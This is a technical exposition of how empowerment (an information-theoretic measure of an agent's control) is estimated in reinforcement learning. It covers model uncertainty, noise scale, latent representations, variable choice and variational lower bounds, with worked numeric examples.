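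Deliberate smoothing can hide control in a similar way. A common precaution with count tables is to add one imaginary observation of every outcome to every row. In the example with 125 sequences and ten random outcomes, each row then assigns 2/11 to the outcome that occurred and 1/11 to each of the others, and the reported empowerment drops from 2.303 nats to 0.031. That is nearly right, since the true value is zero. If the world were instead deterministic, so that a given sequence always led to the same outcome, one trial per sequence could produce the same table. Smoothing would again give 0.031, even though the true value would be 2.303.

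## How the model's uncertainty enters the estimate

Smoothing gives the same low estimate in a random world and in a deterministic one because a table of probabilities does not separate randomness in the world from the agent's ignorance. A fair coin lands heads half the time, however long the agent has watched it. An agent that has never pressed a certain button may also give "the door opens" a probability of one half, although the button either always opens the door or never does. More data removes ignorance but not randomness. Machine learning researchers call randomness aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty.

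*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses a grid world with ice tiles, where the agent slips unpredictably, and ordinary floor tiles that the agent has not yet visited. At first the agent's model spreads its predictions over many outcomes for both kinds of tile. After a few visits, the predictions narrow for the floor but stay spread out for the ice.

True empowerment depends on the environment's randomness but not on the agent's ignorance of the environment, because the real channel is the same whatever the agent knows. An estimate has to handle that ignorance, and the same ignorance can raise or lower the result depending on where it enters the calculation.

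### Averaging the channels or averaging the capacities

Suppose the agent's data leave several models plausible, and the agent gives model θ a probability w(θ). It can average the models' tables into one channel and compute the capacity of that. Or it can compute the capacity of each model and average the results. Because capacity is convex, averaging the tables first never gives the larger number:

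$$C\Big(\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,p_\theta\Big) \;\leq\; \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,C(p_\theta)$$

The gap between the average capacity and the capacity of the averaged channel can be as large as the average capacity itself. Suppose one button opens a door and another shuts it, and two equally plausible models disagree about which is which. Each model has a capacity of ln 2. When their transition probabilities are averaged, either button opens the door half the time, so the capacity of the averaged channel is zero. True empowerment is ln 2 whichever model is right, so the average capacity is exact here, even though the averaged channel implies that the agent has no control.

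Now suppose the models disagree about whether the buttons work at all. In one model, the left button opens the door and the right button leaves it shut. In the other, the door is broken and stays shut whichever button is pressed. In the averaged table, the left button opens the door half the time and the right button never does. The capacity of this averaged channel is ln(5/4) = 0.223 nats, reached by pressing the left button two times in five. Averaging the two models' capacities instead gives half of ln 2, or 0.347 nats. True empowerment is either 0.693 or 0, so neither estimate can be right. The averaged channel gives the smaller estimate, but it is not a lower bound on true empowerment, because it is 0.223 nats too high if the door is broken.

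With a longer horizon, the agent also has to decide when to average over the models. In the earlier example of the door that certainly works, one skill is to press the left button, look at the door, and press the right button if the door is shut. After two steps, this skill leaves the door open under either model, and a matching skill leaves it shut. If the agent follows each model through the whole sequence and averages only the final outcomes, its empowerment over skills is ln 2. If it averages the one-step tables first and chains those, it treats uncertainty that one look would remove as permanent noise. Each press then has an independent 50% chance of leaving the door open, so the empowerment is zero.

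### Control that exists and control the agent can use

The two calculations measure different things. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues made a similar comparison between agents that observe their context, such as which of several situations they are in, and agents that don't. Contextual empowerment is the average of the capacities in each context. It equals the capacity of a channel whose sender and receiver both know the context, and it is never smaller than the empowerment of an agent that ignores the context. Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with the proof, which uses Jensen's inequality. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) also distinguishes "general" empowerment from average context-dependent empowerment.

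The context can be the identity of the correct model. The average capacity is then the control the agent would expect to have if it learned which model was right before acting. The capacity of the averaged channel is the control it has, according to its own beliefs, without being told. An agent in front of the working door has ln 2 nats of control, but will fail half the time if it must open the door with one press.

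It is not obvious which average an agent should use. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) requires a motivation to be computable from the agent's own sensors and world models, and both averages meet that requirement. But a designer asking what a robot could do in a room needs to know how much control exists, while a robot that has to leave the room within seconds needs to know how much control it can use.

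The distinction also affects whether learning increases empowerment. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily increases its empowerment. One press at the working door does raise the capacity of the averaged channel from 0 to ln 2, but true empowerment stays the same because the door's mechanism hasn't changed. Usable control rises only on average. At the door that may be broken, a failed press of the left button lowers the estimate from 0.223 to 0, and a successful press raises it to 0.693. The average afterwards is 0.347, an expected gain of about 0.12 nats.

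The average capacity has no such expected gain. At the door that may be broken, it is 0.347 before the press and, on average, 0.347 after it. This holds in general, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect their average to move in a known direction. An agent that wants to raise its average capacity therefore has no reason to test the button, but one that wants to raise the capacity of the averaged channel does, if it plans ahead for what it will learn. *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2021) turned a related idea into an exploration rule that rewards the agent for improving its empowerment estimator. In simple grid worlds, the agent still looked for new states but concentrated on those where it perceived more influence, and it avoided traps and the more random areas.

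### A Gaussian process that treats ignorance as noise

Jung and colleagues show how these choices affect an agent that computes empowerment on a model it is still learning. Their agent controls a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent must swing it back and forth to bring it upright. The agent learns ten Gaussian processes, one for each combination of a state coordinate (angle or angular velocity) and one of five possible torques.

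A Gaussian process averages over all the functions that could have produced the data, weighted by how plausible they are. These functions give similar predictions near recorded transitions and diverge farther away, so the predicted variance is small near the data and grows with distance from it. Jung and colleagues use this variance as the noise of the channel, so they calculate the capacity of an averaged channel.

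The model's uncertainty usually lowers the empowerment estimate in places the agent has not visited. In the earlier example of the pushed object, a push of power 1 and a true noise variance of 0.01 give an empowerment of 2.308 nats. If the agent has no data from a region and its ignorance adds a variance of 1, the estimate there is ½ ln(1 + 1/1.01) = 0.344 nats. The estimate is nearly two nats lower, even though the object responds to a push there exactly as it does elsewhere.

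But uncertainty can also raise the empowerment estimate when the model is more uncertain about some actions than others. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and neither affects an object whose position varies randomly with variance 0.01. The agent has pressed the left button many times and never the right one, so it predicts a variance of 0.01 after the left button and 1 after the right. Under this model, an object far from the centre is strong evidence that the agent pressed the right button. If both buttons are equally likely, the estimated mutual information between button and position is about 0.43 nats, although the true value is zero. The pendulum agent could make the same error, because it trains the processes for each torque only on transitions where it used that torque.

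An agent that simply moved to the state with the highest estimate would tend to stay where its data are. Jung and colleagues correct for this with a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. For each torque, the agent predicts the next state and computes the empowerment c of that state. It then adds up the variances of the predicted coordinates to get an uncertainty u, and raises the score in proportion:

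$$\tilde c = c + \frac{u-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\,\big(\ln N_n - c\big)$$

Here α and β are the smallest and largest values of u, and N_n is the number of action sequences. A channel with N_n sequences has a capacity of at most ln N_n. The score rises from c at the lowest uncertainty to ln N_n at the highest. For the pendulum agent's 125 three-step sequences, ln N_n is 4.83. If c is 1.0 and the uncertainty is halfway between its limits, the score is 1.0 + 0.5 × 3.83 = 2.91 nats. The agent would choose that state over a familiar one with an empowerment of 2.5.

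The upper limit is often higher than any world could provide. On the open grid, three steps reach 25 cells, so a complete model would give at most ln 25 = 3.22 nats, but the correction moves uncertain states toward 4.83. The formula's uncertainty term also measures how well the agent can predict its next step, while c depends on predictions of the three steps after that, so an agent that knew exactly how to reach a doorway but nothing about the room beyond would get no bonus for going there.

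The method worked well on the pendulum. Each episode lasted 500 steps and began with the pendulum hanging down. The agent retrained its model after every ten transitions and settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes. Jung and colleagues compared it with RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that explores by treating unvisited states as highly attractive. RMAX took 23, 60, 117 and 165 episodes to settle on grids of size 25, 50, 75 and 100. Both agents were scored with a penalty of one point for nearly every step spent away from the upright position. Once both had settled, RMAX did somewhat better, incurring about 56 points per episode compared with about 78 for the empowerment agent. This is expected, because RMAX was minimising the penalty and the empowerment agent did not use it.

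The comparison shows that an agent can learn to balance a pendulum by using empowerment on a partly learned model. It does not show how much the correction contributed, because RMAX is also optimistic. The Gaussian processes could generalise from a few transitions to nearby states, whereas RMAX had to try each torque in each cell of its grid and also had to learn the cost. Treating uncertainty as a reason to explore was safe in this task because the pendulum's own dynamics are deterministic, so nearly all of the agent's uncertainty came from not yet knowing them.

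### Optimism and pessimism

An agent can also use the highest or lowest capacity among its plausible models instead of an average. For the two doors, the options are as follows, in nats:

| Quantity | Which button opens the door? | Do the buttons work? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capacity | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average capacity | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Capacity of the averaged channel | 0 | 0.223 |
| Lowest capacity | 0.693 | 0 |
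| True empowerment | 0.693 | 0.693 or 0 |

The lowest capacity across the models does not overstate how much control exists, as long as the real channel is among them. It can still mislead an agent that has to act at once, because it is 0.693 for the door whose buttons the agent cannot tell apart. The capacity of the averaged channel is zero for that door but above zero for a broken door, so neither estimate is always the more cautious one.

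Optimism is useful for exploring because the agent goes to the state it has overrated, collects data and lowers its estimate, at least when the uncertainty comes from ignorance. But the optimistic score is deliberately wrong as a measurement. In a completely unfamiliar state, the formula of Jung and colleagues gives 4.83 nats even if the state is a trap with no control at all. An agent can avoid treating this score as a measurement of control by keeping both numbers, using c as the measurement and the optimistic score only to choose where to go.

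Pessimism is safer when the agent will rely on its estimate of control. A robot that enters a room assuming it can open the door from inside loses far more by overestimating its control than by underestimating it. But a pessimistic agent may never try a button, and so never learn that it works.

Mantiuk and colleagues observed something like this in their grid world. Their simpler agent counts transitions and starts from a uniform table, which predicts the same outcomes for every action. The agent therefore estimates zero empowerment in any state where it has tried nothing. A single trial then outweighs the uniform guess by about 100 to 1. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed in its starting state. It never fell into the lava on some tiles, but it discovered almost nothing. The uniform table is a likely reason. Another possible reason is that the agent measured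 empowerment over one step, with three actions. Empowerment could not exceed ln 3 in any state, so even a perfect model might have given the agent little reason to leave.

An agent rewarded for information gain, meaning how much it expects its model to improve, discovered the most states but often slid off the ice into the lava. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world, avoided uncontrollable places once it recognised them, and discovered more states per death than an agent given either reward alone.

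There is a mathematical reason to expect the sum to help. Let Θ be the unknown correct model and fix how often the agent chooses each action, independently of Θ. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

$$I(A;S') + I(\Theta;S'\,|\,A) \;=\; I(A;S'\,|\,\Theta) + I(\Theta;S')$$

The left side adds the expected information gain to the information carried by the averaged channel. On the right, I(A;S'|Θ) is the average of the information in the separate models, and I(Θ;S') is never negative, so the sum is at least that average. Adding information gain therefore turns a pessimistic score into an optimistic one. At the door with two indistinguishable buttons, the averaged channel carries no information, but either press would reveal the correct model, so the sum is 0 + 0.693 nats. At the door that may be broken, the sum is 0.562 nats if the agent presses both buttons equally often, compared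 with an average of 0.347 for the separate models. Mantiuk and colleagues calculate information gain slightly differently, as the expected change in the table after one more observation, so the identity only roughly describes their agent.

Unlike a bonus for total variance, information gain should ignore randomness, because the agent learns nothing from another slip on ice it already knows well. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested Dreamer, an agent that learns its own compressed representation of the world from images. When rewarded for information gain, it still fixated on walls that moved at random. When rewarded for empowerment alone, it explored the corner room where it started but never got past the exit. Combining the two rewards helped, but less than it had for the agent that counted transitions.

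### Ensembles and sampled models

Training a large neural network produces one model rather than a list of plausible ones, so researchers often train an ensemble of several networks that learn from similar data but start from different random weights. Where the networks disagree, the agent probably lacks knowledge. The agent could compute the capacity of each network and the capacity of their averaged predictions. The gap between the two results would suggest how much of the estimate depends on knowledge the agent lacks. In a related method, posterior sampling, the agent draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were correct until new data arrive.

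Both methods are common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, but very little work from 2025 or 2026 applies them to empowerment. Kobayashi's method has no ensemble to show where its learned model is unreliable. Ji and colleagues estimate empowerment from the skills their agent can already carry out, without modeling the channel. Their estimate is therefore closer to the control the agent can use now than to the control available in the environment. If the agent has not yet learned to open doors, a room full of doors adds little to its estimate. Their algorithm does not track whether a low value means that the state offers few options or that the agent has not yet learned to use them.

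An ensemble would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the agent has tried every action sequence once, and each network or table learns from a random resample of that data. If the resampling keeps one trial of each sequence, all the tables are identical. In the earlier example with 125 sequences and ten random outcomes, every table would have a capacity of ln 10, as would their average. The gap between the two calculations would be zero, which would suggest that the agent has nothing left to learn, even though the estimate would be 2.303 nats too high.

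Drawing models from a full probability distribution avoids this false agreement, but the result then depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose the agent in that example has no data and considers every possible table equally plausible. Averaging the tables gives a channel with uniform rows, which has zero capacity. But most individual tables have rows that differ, so averaging their capacities instead gives at least 0.37 nats. This value comes entirely from the agent's initial assumptions, so it isn't evidence of control.

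For models that predict in a compressed representation, as Dreamer does, it is also unclear whether disagreement among an ensemble's networks is a good measure of their uncertainty. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that researchers use such measures to make agents more robust, guide exploration and keep agents safe, and that all these uses assume that uncertainty in the compressed representation reflects how reliable the model's long-term predictions are. The paper re-examines that assumption for Dreamer's family of models and describes limits to how well ensembles can quantify their own uncertainty. An empowerment estimate that relied on ensemble disagreement would need the same assumption. If the networks all made the same error, their agreement would make a wrong prediction look reliable.

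## Why the noise scale and the choice of variables decide the answer in continuous spaces

Even with a perfect world model, an agent with continuous states and actions can have infinite empowerment. For the pushed object, empowerment is ½ ln(1 + P/σ²), where P is the push power and σ² is the noise variance. With P = 1, empowerment is 2.308 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 4.605 nats at 0.0001. Each further division of the variance by 100 adds about ln 10 = 2.303 nats, so empowerment goes to infinity as the variance goes to zero.

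An agent that can push an object by any amount can encode a message in the decimal places of the push. If nothing disturbs the object and an observer can measure its position exactly, the observer can read every digit, and each digit carries up to ln 10 nats. The object need not move far, because making every push a thousand times weaker removes only three of infinitely many digits. In a simulator the number of digits is finite. A standard 64-bit number between 1 and 2 has 2^52 possible values, so one such coordinate can carry at most about 36 nats. This limit comes from the number format and does not measure the agent's control.

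*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* derives the same divergence for an agent that infers actions from outcomes. It adds that an agent can inflate its empowerment by making its actions larger, and recommends limiting the range of actions and adding noise to the actions or observations.

Limiting the agent to a finite list of actions keeps empowerment finite, but without noise its value is nearly the same in every state. The pendulum agent of Jung and colleagues has 125 action sequences, so its empowerment can be at most ln 125, or about 4.83 nats. In a smooth system without noise, two different sequences almost never end in exactly the same state, so nearly every state would score 4.83, whether the pendulum was hanging down or balanced upright. For this reason, Jung and colleagues added Gaussian noise even in the experiments where they knew the dynamics exactly.

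### What the added noise decides

The noise can be interpreted as the limited resolution of the agent's sensors or motors. A physical robot can actually have such a limit. If its sensor cannot distinguish angles less than a degree apart, the robot cannot perceive the effects of finer control, and the original definition of empowerment does not count that control. A simulated agent has no such limit unless someone chooses one.

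Suppose an agent has five actions. On firm ground they take it to positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and in deep mud to −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the five outcomes are distinguishable in both places, and empowerment is ln 5 = 1.609 nats in each. If the standard deviation is 10, empowerment is below 0.02 nats in both. Only when the noise is between these extremes can the agent tell from its empowerment that mud restricts it. At a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, empowerment is more than 1 nat on firm ground and less than 0.2 nats in the mud.

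Jung and colleagues describe the same two failures. With too little noise, empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere, and with too much, the effects of different actions become hard to tell apart. The right amount also depends on the horizon and on how often the agent can change its action. They could only choose these settings by trial and error, separately for each task.

They settled on a variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and the gymnast, and 0.001 for the bicycle. A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. The simulated bicycle counts as fallen when it leans by more than 12 degrees, so with the pendulum's setting, one standard deviation of noise would have covered almost half the range between upright and fallen. The units matter too. If they had recorded the pendulum's angle in degrees and kept the variance at 0.01, the standard deviation of the noise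 on the angle would have been 57 times smaller.

The noise level can even reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose that in one state the agent can move an object along a single line, with a mean squared displacement of up to 100. In another it can move the object in two independent directions, but only with a mean squared displacement of up to 4 in each. Their empowerment in nats is:

| Noise variance | One strong direction | Two weak directions |
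|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 2.308 | 1.609 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 5.994 |

The ranking of the two states reverses at a noise variance of about 0.17. When noise is high, empowerment depends mainly on how far the agent can move things, and when noise is low, it depends mainly on how many directions the agent controls. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore choose between the states according to the noise variance set in its code. Unlike real noise, which a learned model can misjudge, this variance has no correct value until someone chooses a resolution.

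### Fixed noise in a learned representation

Agents that see images usually compress them first. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, a latent vector, and the agent predicts and plans in the space of those vectors. In principle this need not affect empowerment, because capacity stays the same under any invertible relabelling of the outcomes. If the encoder multiplies every distance by c, it multiplies both the signal power and the noise variance by c², and the ratio is unchanged:

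$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{c^2P}{c^2\sigma^2}\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This works only if the noise goes through the encoder along with the signal. If the method instead assumes one unit of noise in the latent space regardless of the encoder, the estimate becomes ½ ln(1 + c²P). With P = 1, an encoder that stretches distances tenfold raises the estimate from 0.347 to 2.308 nats, although nothing in the world has changed. The same stretch can add up to 2.303 nats per latent direction, so 32 directions could add more than 70. Uneven stretching is worse because it alters the ranking of states. If the encoder stretches distances in one room but not in the next, the estimate will be higher in the first room even if the two are identical.

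### The latent Gaussian-channel method

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds an estimator on a latent space of this kind. The capacity of a continuous channel has no general formula, but it can be solved exactly when the outcome is a linear function of the action plus Gaussian noise. The paper's method, Latent-GCE, learns a representation in which the world approximately has that form.

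1. The agent acts and records the observation at the start, a sequence of actions, and the observation after the last action.
2. One encoder turns the observations into latent vectors, and another turns the whole action sequence into a single latent action. Two decoders learn to reconstruct the originals.
3. A further network takes the starting latent vector and produces a matrix G. The predicted final vector is G multiplied by the latent action, so it is linear in the action but can depend on the starting state in any way.
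4. A singular value decomposition of G finds the independent directions in which the agent can act, and a number gᵢ for how strongly each one moves the latent state.
5. The algorithm divides a fixed power budget P among those directions to get the largest capacity.

With one unit of noise in every direction, the standard formula for that capacity is

$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i\le P}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\!\left(1+g_i^2\,p_i\right)$$

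The solution, which engineers call water-filling, gives power to the strongest direction first and then to weaker ones as the budget grows. If g is 2 in one direction and 1 in another, a budget of 0.5 goes entirely to the stronger direction and gives 0.549 nats. A budget of 1 splits into 0.875 for the stronger direction and 0.125 for the weaker one, and gives 0.811 nats. Stretching the latent space tenfold raises the result for a budget of 1 to 4.618 nats.

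The 2021 paper and its 2019 precursor, *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, print gᵢ where the standard formula has gᵢ². In the example with a budget of 1, their formula gives 0.570 nats instead of 0.811. It also weakens the effect of stretching but doesn't remove it.

The power budget stops the agent from raising the estimate with ever larger actions, but it applies to latent actions, whose scale is also arbitrary. If the action encoder makes every latent action ten times smaller, G must become ten times larger to predict the same outcomes, and the same budget then allows ten times the effect. The reconstruction error discourages the encoder from discarding information, but it doesn't fix the scale either, because a decoder can undo any stretching.

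The prediction error does depend on scale. Shrinking the latent space tenfold divides the squared prediction error by 100, with no loss of reconstruction quality if the decoder compensates. Minimising the error therefore favours a smaller latent space, which lowers the empowerment estimate. The 2019 version penalises any latent vector or latent action whose average squared coordinate differs from 1. According to the paper, this stops the vectors from shrinking and makes empowerment values comparable between training runs, and even between environments. The 2021 training objective contains only the reconstruction and prediction errors.

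The penalty controls only the overall length of a vector, so the encoder can still use most of that length to represent the background and little to represent the object the agent is moving. Both versions also fit G to average outcomes and assume unit noise instead of measuring the real noise, so a slippery floor and a firm one get the same score if a push has the same average effect on each.

The experiments suggest that the method often ranks states sensibly. When the agent saw a pendulum only as pairs of 64 by 64 images, the method gave high values to the upright position, and an agent trained on those values swung the pendulum up and balanced it. Mohamed and Rezende's method did not give the upright position a high value. Zhao and colleagues also kept Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, standing for 200 steps, whereas it fell over under a random policy. Only these two tasks test the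 learned encoders. In the simpler control tasks, the encoders were identity maps, which leave the state unchanged, so no stretching could occur.

The paper normalised each method's empowerment map before comparing them, because the methods' outputs were on different scales. The comparisons therefore support the ordering of states by empowerment, but not the values in nats. The paper also calls the estimator unbiased, which could be true only if the real channel were linear and had exactly the assumed noise.

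The size of an empowerment estimate in nats matters once a designer adds it to another reward. In one experiment, an agent could reach a goal through a short, narrow tunnel or a longer, wider one. Its reward was 1 at the goal plus β times its empowerment. As β rose from 1/1600 to 1/800, the agent's preference for the wider tunnel grew. An encoder that doubled every difference in empowerment would have had the same effect as doubling β.

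One way to prevent this inflation is to measure the outcome outside the latent space. In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) define empowerment as the mutual information between the agent's skill and the observation when the skill ends. They use the encoder only to give the policy its input at each step, so stretching the latent space doesn't change the true empowerment. They prove that, on average, no encoder can give more empowerment than one that keeps everything relevant to predicting the next observation.

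A poor encoder can only lower the value. Suppose it gives every position in a room the same code. An agent that knows only the code could be anywhere in the room, so "move right" and "move down" both lead to large, overlapping regions, and an observer cannot tell the two skills apart.

### Which variables count

Even when outcomes are measured in the original observations, the designer still has to choose which variables count, because the mutual information formula treats them all alike. Suppose a robot has eight joints and can kick a ball when it is close enough, and that it controls each joint and each of the ball's two coordinates with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. Each variable it controls then contributes 2.308 nats. In an empty corner, the eight joints give 18.5 nats. If the robot has to hold three joints still to keep its balance next to the ball, the other five joints and the two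 ball coordinates give 16.2 nats. An agent that maximised this total would stay in the corner and move its joints. If only the ball's position counts, the total is zero in the corner and 4.6 nats next to the ball.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues restrict the measured state because an agent may otherwise gain high empowerment by disturbing meaningless variables that it controls. In a closed arena with a four-legged robot and a ball, they measured all 42 degrees of freedom in one run, including joint angles, and only the ball's position in another. In a task with a gripper and three cubes, they measured only the cubes' nine coordinates. The restriction applies to the classifier that identifies skills from their outcomes, while the policy still receives the full observation.

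In Crafter the full observation has 1,345 numbers, but they measured control over only the inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over those would include the ability to lower them, so a skill for getting hurt would count as an achievement. The house the agent builds is not in the inventory either, so it presumably raised the estimate by keeping the agent alive to collect and make more things.

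Restricting the variables works, but someone has to know which ones matter, and empowerment was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Part of the choice can be automated. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, an ICML 2026 paper, studies what a decoder learns when it predicts the agent's skill from the starting state and a later state. The decoder's "forward" representation groups starting states that offer the same futures, so two maze cells that differ only in wall colour get the same code.

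Its "backward" representation groups later states that the agent reaches in the same ways. Suppose a door is randomly locked or open. The cell in front of it gets the same backward code in both cases because the agent walks there in the same way, but its forward code differs because the agent can go through the door only when it is open.

The paper's proof that both representations ignore features irrelevant to control assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the decoder gives exactly the right probabilities, and that the representations keep only what the decoder needs. The paper also finds that forcing the two representations to be identical lowers the mutual information between skills and outcomes. Latent-GCE uses one encoder for both the starting and the final observation, but the experiment did not test that method.

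This would remove a flickering light or a passing cloud from the measured state but keep the robot's joints, which it controls. The paper gives conditions under which the representations keep every controllable feature. Its requirement that they keep nothing unneeded determines only which states share a code, not how far apart different codes are. For backward codes, however, the paper shows that the distance between two codes can measure how differently the agent reaches the two states.

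### Much control, little use

Even with the right variables, control can be too fine to be useful. A robot that can place a ball at any of a million points within a millimetre of a mark has high empowerment over the ball, but few tasks would reward one of those points much more than another.

Ji and colleagues prove a formal version of this in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. The agent starts in a state from which each of K skills takes it, in one step and without error, to a different target state, where it stays permanently. The outcome is the agent's state at a random time, which is the target with probability γ and the starting state otherwise. The outcome identifies the skill if it is a target and gives no information about the skill otherwise, so the empowerment is γ ln K.

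They then place all K targets inside a ball of radius ε and assume a bounded reward that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Two targets are at most 2ε apart, so the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. For γ = 0.95, a million targets and a radius of 0.001, the agent has 13.1 nats of empowerment, but its choice of skill changes the expected reward by at most 0.0019. With a continuum of targets, the empowerment is infinite and the limit on the difference in expected reward stays the same.

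Information ignores distance, and another result in the paper shows how. Let 𝒫(s) be the set of all distributions over future states that the agent can bring about from s. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\min_{q}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here q acts as the centre of the set, and empowerment is the set's radius, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence depends on how much distributions overlap, so two outcome distributions that don't overlap count as equally different whether they are a millimetre or a kilometre apart.

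In a small grid world, empowerment is a sensible measure. When a key at the end of a hallway opened extra cells, an agent trained to maximise empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid.

For discrete states, the paper proves that empowerment does guarantee some usefulness. Suppose each state receives its own random reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance equal to the number of states. The agent sees the rewards and picks its best skill. On average it then earns at least

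$$J \;\geq\; \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c\approx 0.8$$

which is about half the mutual information between its skills and their outcomes. If the skills achieve an empowerment of 1.609 nats, the expected reward is at least 0.80. The guarantee depends on the independence of the rewards. Each distinguishable state is like another lottery ticket, so an agent that can reach more of them can expect a better prize. When the reward is smooth and the states are close together, the tickets all have nearly the same number.

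Even when a lower bound holds, the more empowered of two states can be the less useful one. In the paper's counterexample, one state has two skills, each of which always reaches its own target. Another has three skills, each of which reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. Ignoring the time spent in the starting state, empowerment is 0.693 nats with the two reliable skills and 0.394 with the three unreliable ones. Yet under random rewards of the kind above, the agent earns 0.953 on average with three skills and 0.798 with two, because a third target gives it another chance of a high reward.

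The guarantee can vanish even for discrete states if rewards favour particular directions. In the construction with K targets, a reward that is always equal across the targets gives the agent no reason to prefer one skill over another, however large K is. The same problem arises for the robot with the ball if the reward depends only on the ball and the robot's skills differ only in how it moves its legs.

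Adding noise would remove the collapse in the tiny ball. If the targets lie on a line and the noise has a standard deviation of ε, the empowerment is at most 0.347 nats, however many targets there are. But choosing that noise level requires knowing the distance over which rewards change appreciably, which is again knowledge about the task.

### A wrong estimate or a wrong definition

In the tiny-ball example, empowerment would be a poor guide to what the agent can usefully do even if the channel model and the capacity estimate were both exact. More data cannot help, because the fault is in the definition. The same is true when joint angles outweigh a ball, or when a finer noise setting reverses a ranking. Latent stretching, however, is an estimation error. Once the measured variables and their noise are fixed, empowerment has a true value, and an estimate that changes with the encoder's scale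 is wrong.

The two kinds of fault are easy to confuse. Early methods that learned skills by maximising information performed inconsistently, and according to Levy and colleagues, some researchers concluded that empowerment cannot produce meaningful skills in continuous settings. These researchers proposed objectives that take distance into account, either by limiting how quickly the representation can change with the state or by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

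Levy and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the lower bound that older methods used to estimate empowerment. It badly understated the diversity of any set of skills unlike the current one, so the agent had little incentive to change its skills. With a tighter bound, their agents learned significantly more skills than leading methods. Both diagnoses can be right, since a tighter bound counts distinguishable skills more accurately but does not make the differences between them affect a smooth reward.

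## How variational lower bounds become loose, collapse or stop being bounds

Decoder methods usually rely on the lower bound that Levy and colleagues blame for many problems. The inequality behind this bound holds for any decoder, but a valid bound can still be useless for comparing states, and many implementations change the calculation so that the inequality no longer applies.

### The Barber-Agakov bound

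David Barber and Felix Agakov published the bound in 2003. It starts from mutual information, written as the drop in uncertainty about the action once an onlooker sees the outcome:

$$I(A;S'\,|\,s) = H(A\,|\,s) - H(A\,|\,S',s) = H(A\,|\,s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(a\,|\,s,s')\big]$$

The last term contains the posterior p(a|s,s′), which is the true probability that the agent took action a, given where it ended up. To calculate the posterior, the agent would need to know how likely s′ is after every action it might have taken. Barber and Agakov replace the posterior with a decoder q. Writing ln p as ln q + ln(p/q) shows the cost of this replacement:

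$$I(A;S'\,|\,s) = \underbrace{H(A\,|\,s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a\,|\,s,s')\big]}_{\text{lower bound}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a\,|\,s,s')\,\|\,q(a\,|\,s,s')\big)\Big]}_{\text{gap}}$$

The gap is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the posterior and the decoder. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the decoder matches the posterior for every outcome that occurs.

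For example, suppose an agent presses two buttons equally often, and each lights its own lamp 75% of the time and the other lamp otherwise. The mutual information is 0.131 nats. A decoder that is 90% sure of the matching button gives a bound of ln 2 + 0.75 ln 0.9 + 0.25 ln 0.1 = 0.038 nats. The gap of 0.092 nats is the KL divergence between the true odds of 75 to 25 and the decoder's odds of 90 to 10. The decoder always favours the more likely button, but because it is overconfident, the bound misses most of the agent's control.

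The bound can rise because a better decoder shrinks the gap between the bound and the true mutual information, which leaves the agent's control unchanged. It can also rise because the source or the skills change, which can alter the control, the gap or both. An agent that sees only the bound cannot tell these cases apart. Contrastive and Donsker-Varadhan estimators bound the same information differently, but they have their own problems when samples are limited.

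### Fitting the decoder to real outcomes

Mohamed and Rezende turned the bound into a training procedure for neural networks. Each round has five steps.

1. The agent acts, and records where it started, which sequence of actions it took and where it ended up.
2. It trains the decoder to give the recorded sequence a high probability. The decoder predicts the actions one at a time from the starting state, the final state and the previous action.
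3. It scores each sequence by the average log probability that the decoder gives it, u(a) = E[ln q(a|s,s′)]. For a fixed decoder, the best source is ω*(a|s) = exp(βu(a))/Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one.
4. Z(s) is a sum over every possible sequence, which is usually too many to add up. The agent therefore trains a network h(a|s) to approximate the source and another network ψ(s) to approximate ln Z(s). It adjusts them until ln h + ψ is close to β ln q on the recorded data.
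5. It reports ψ(s)/β as the empowerment of state s.

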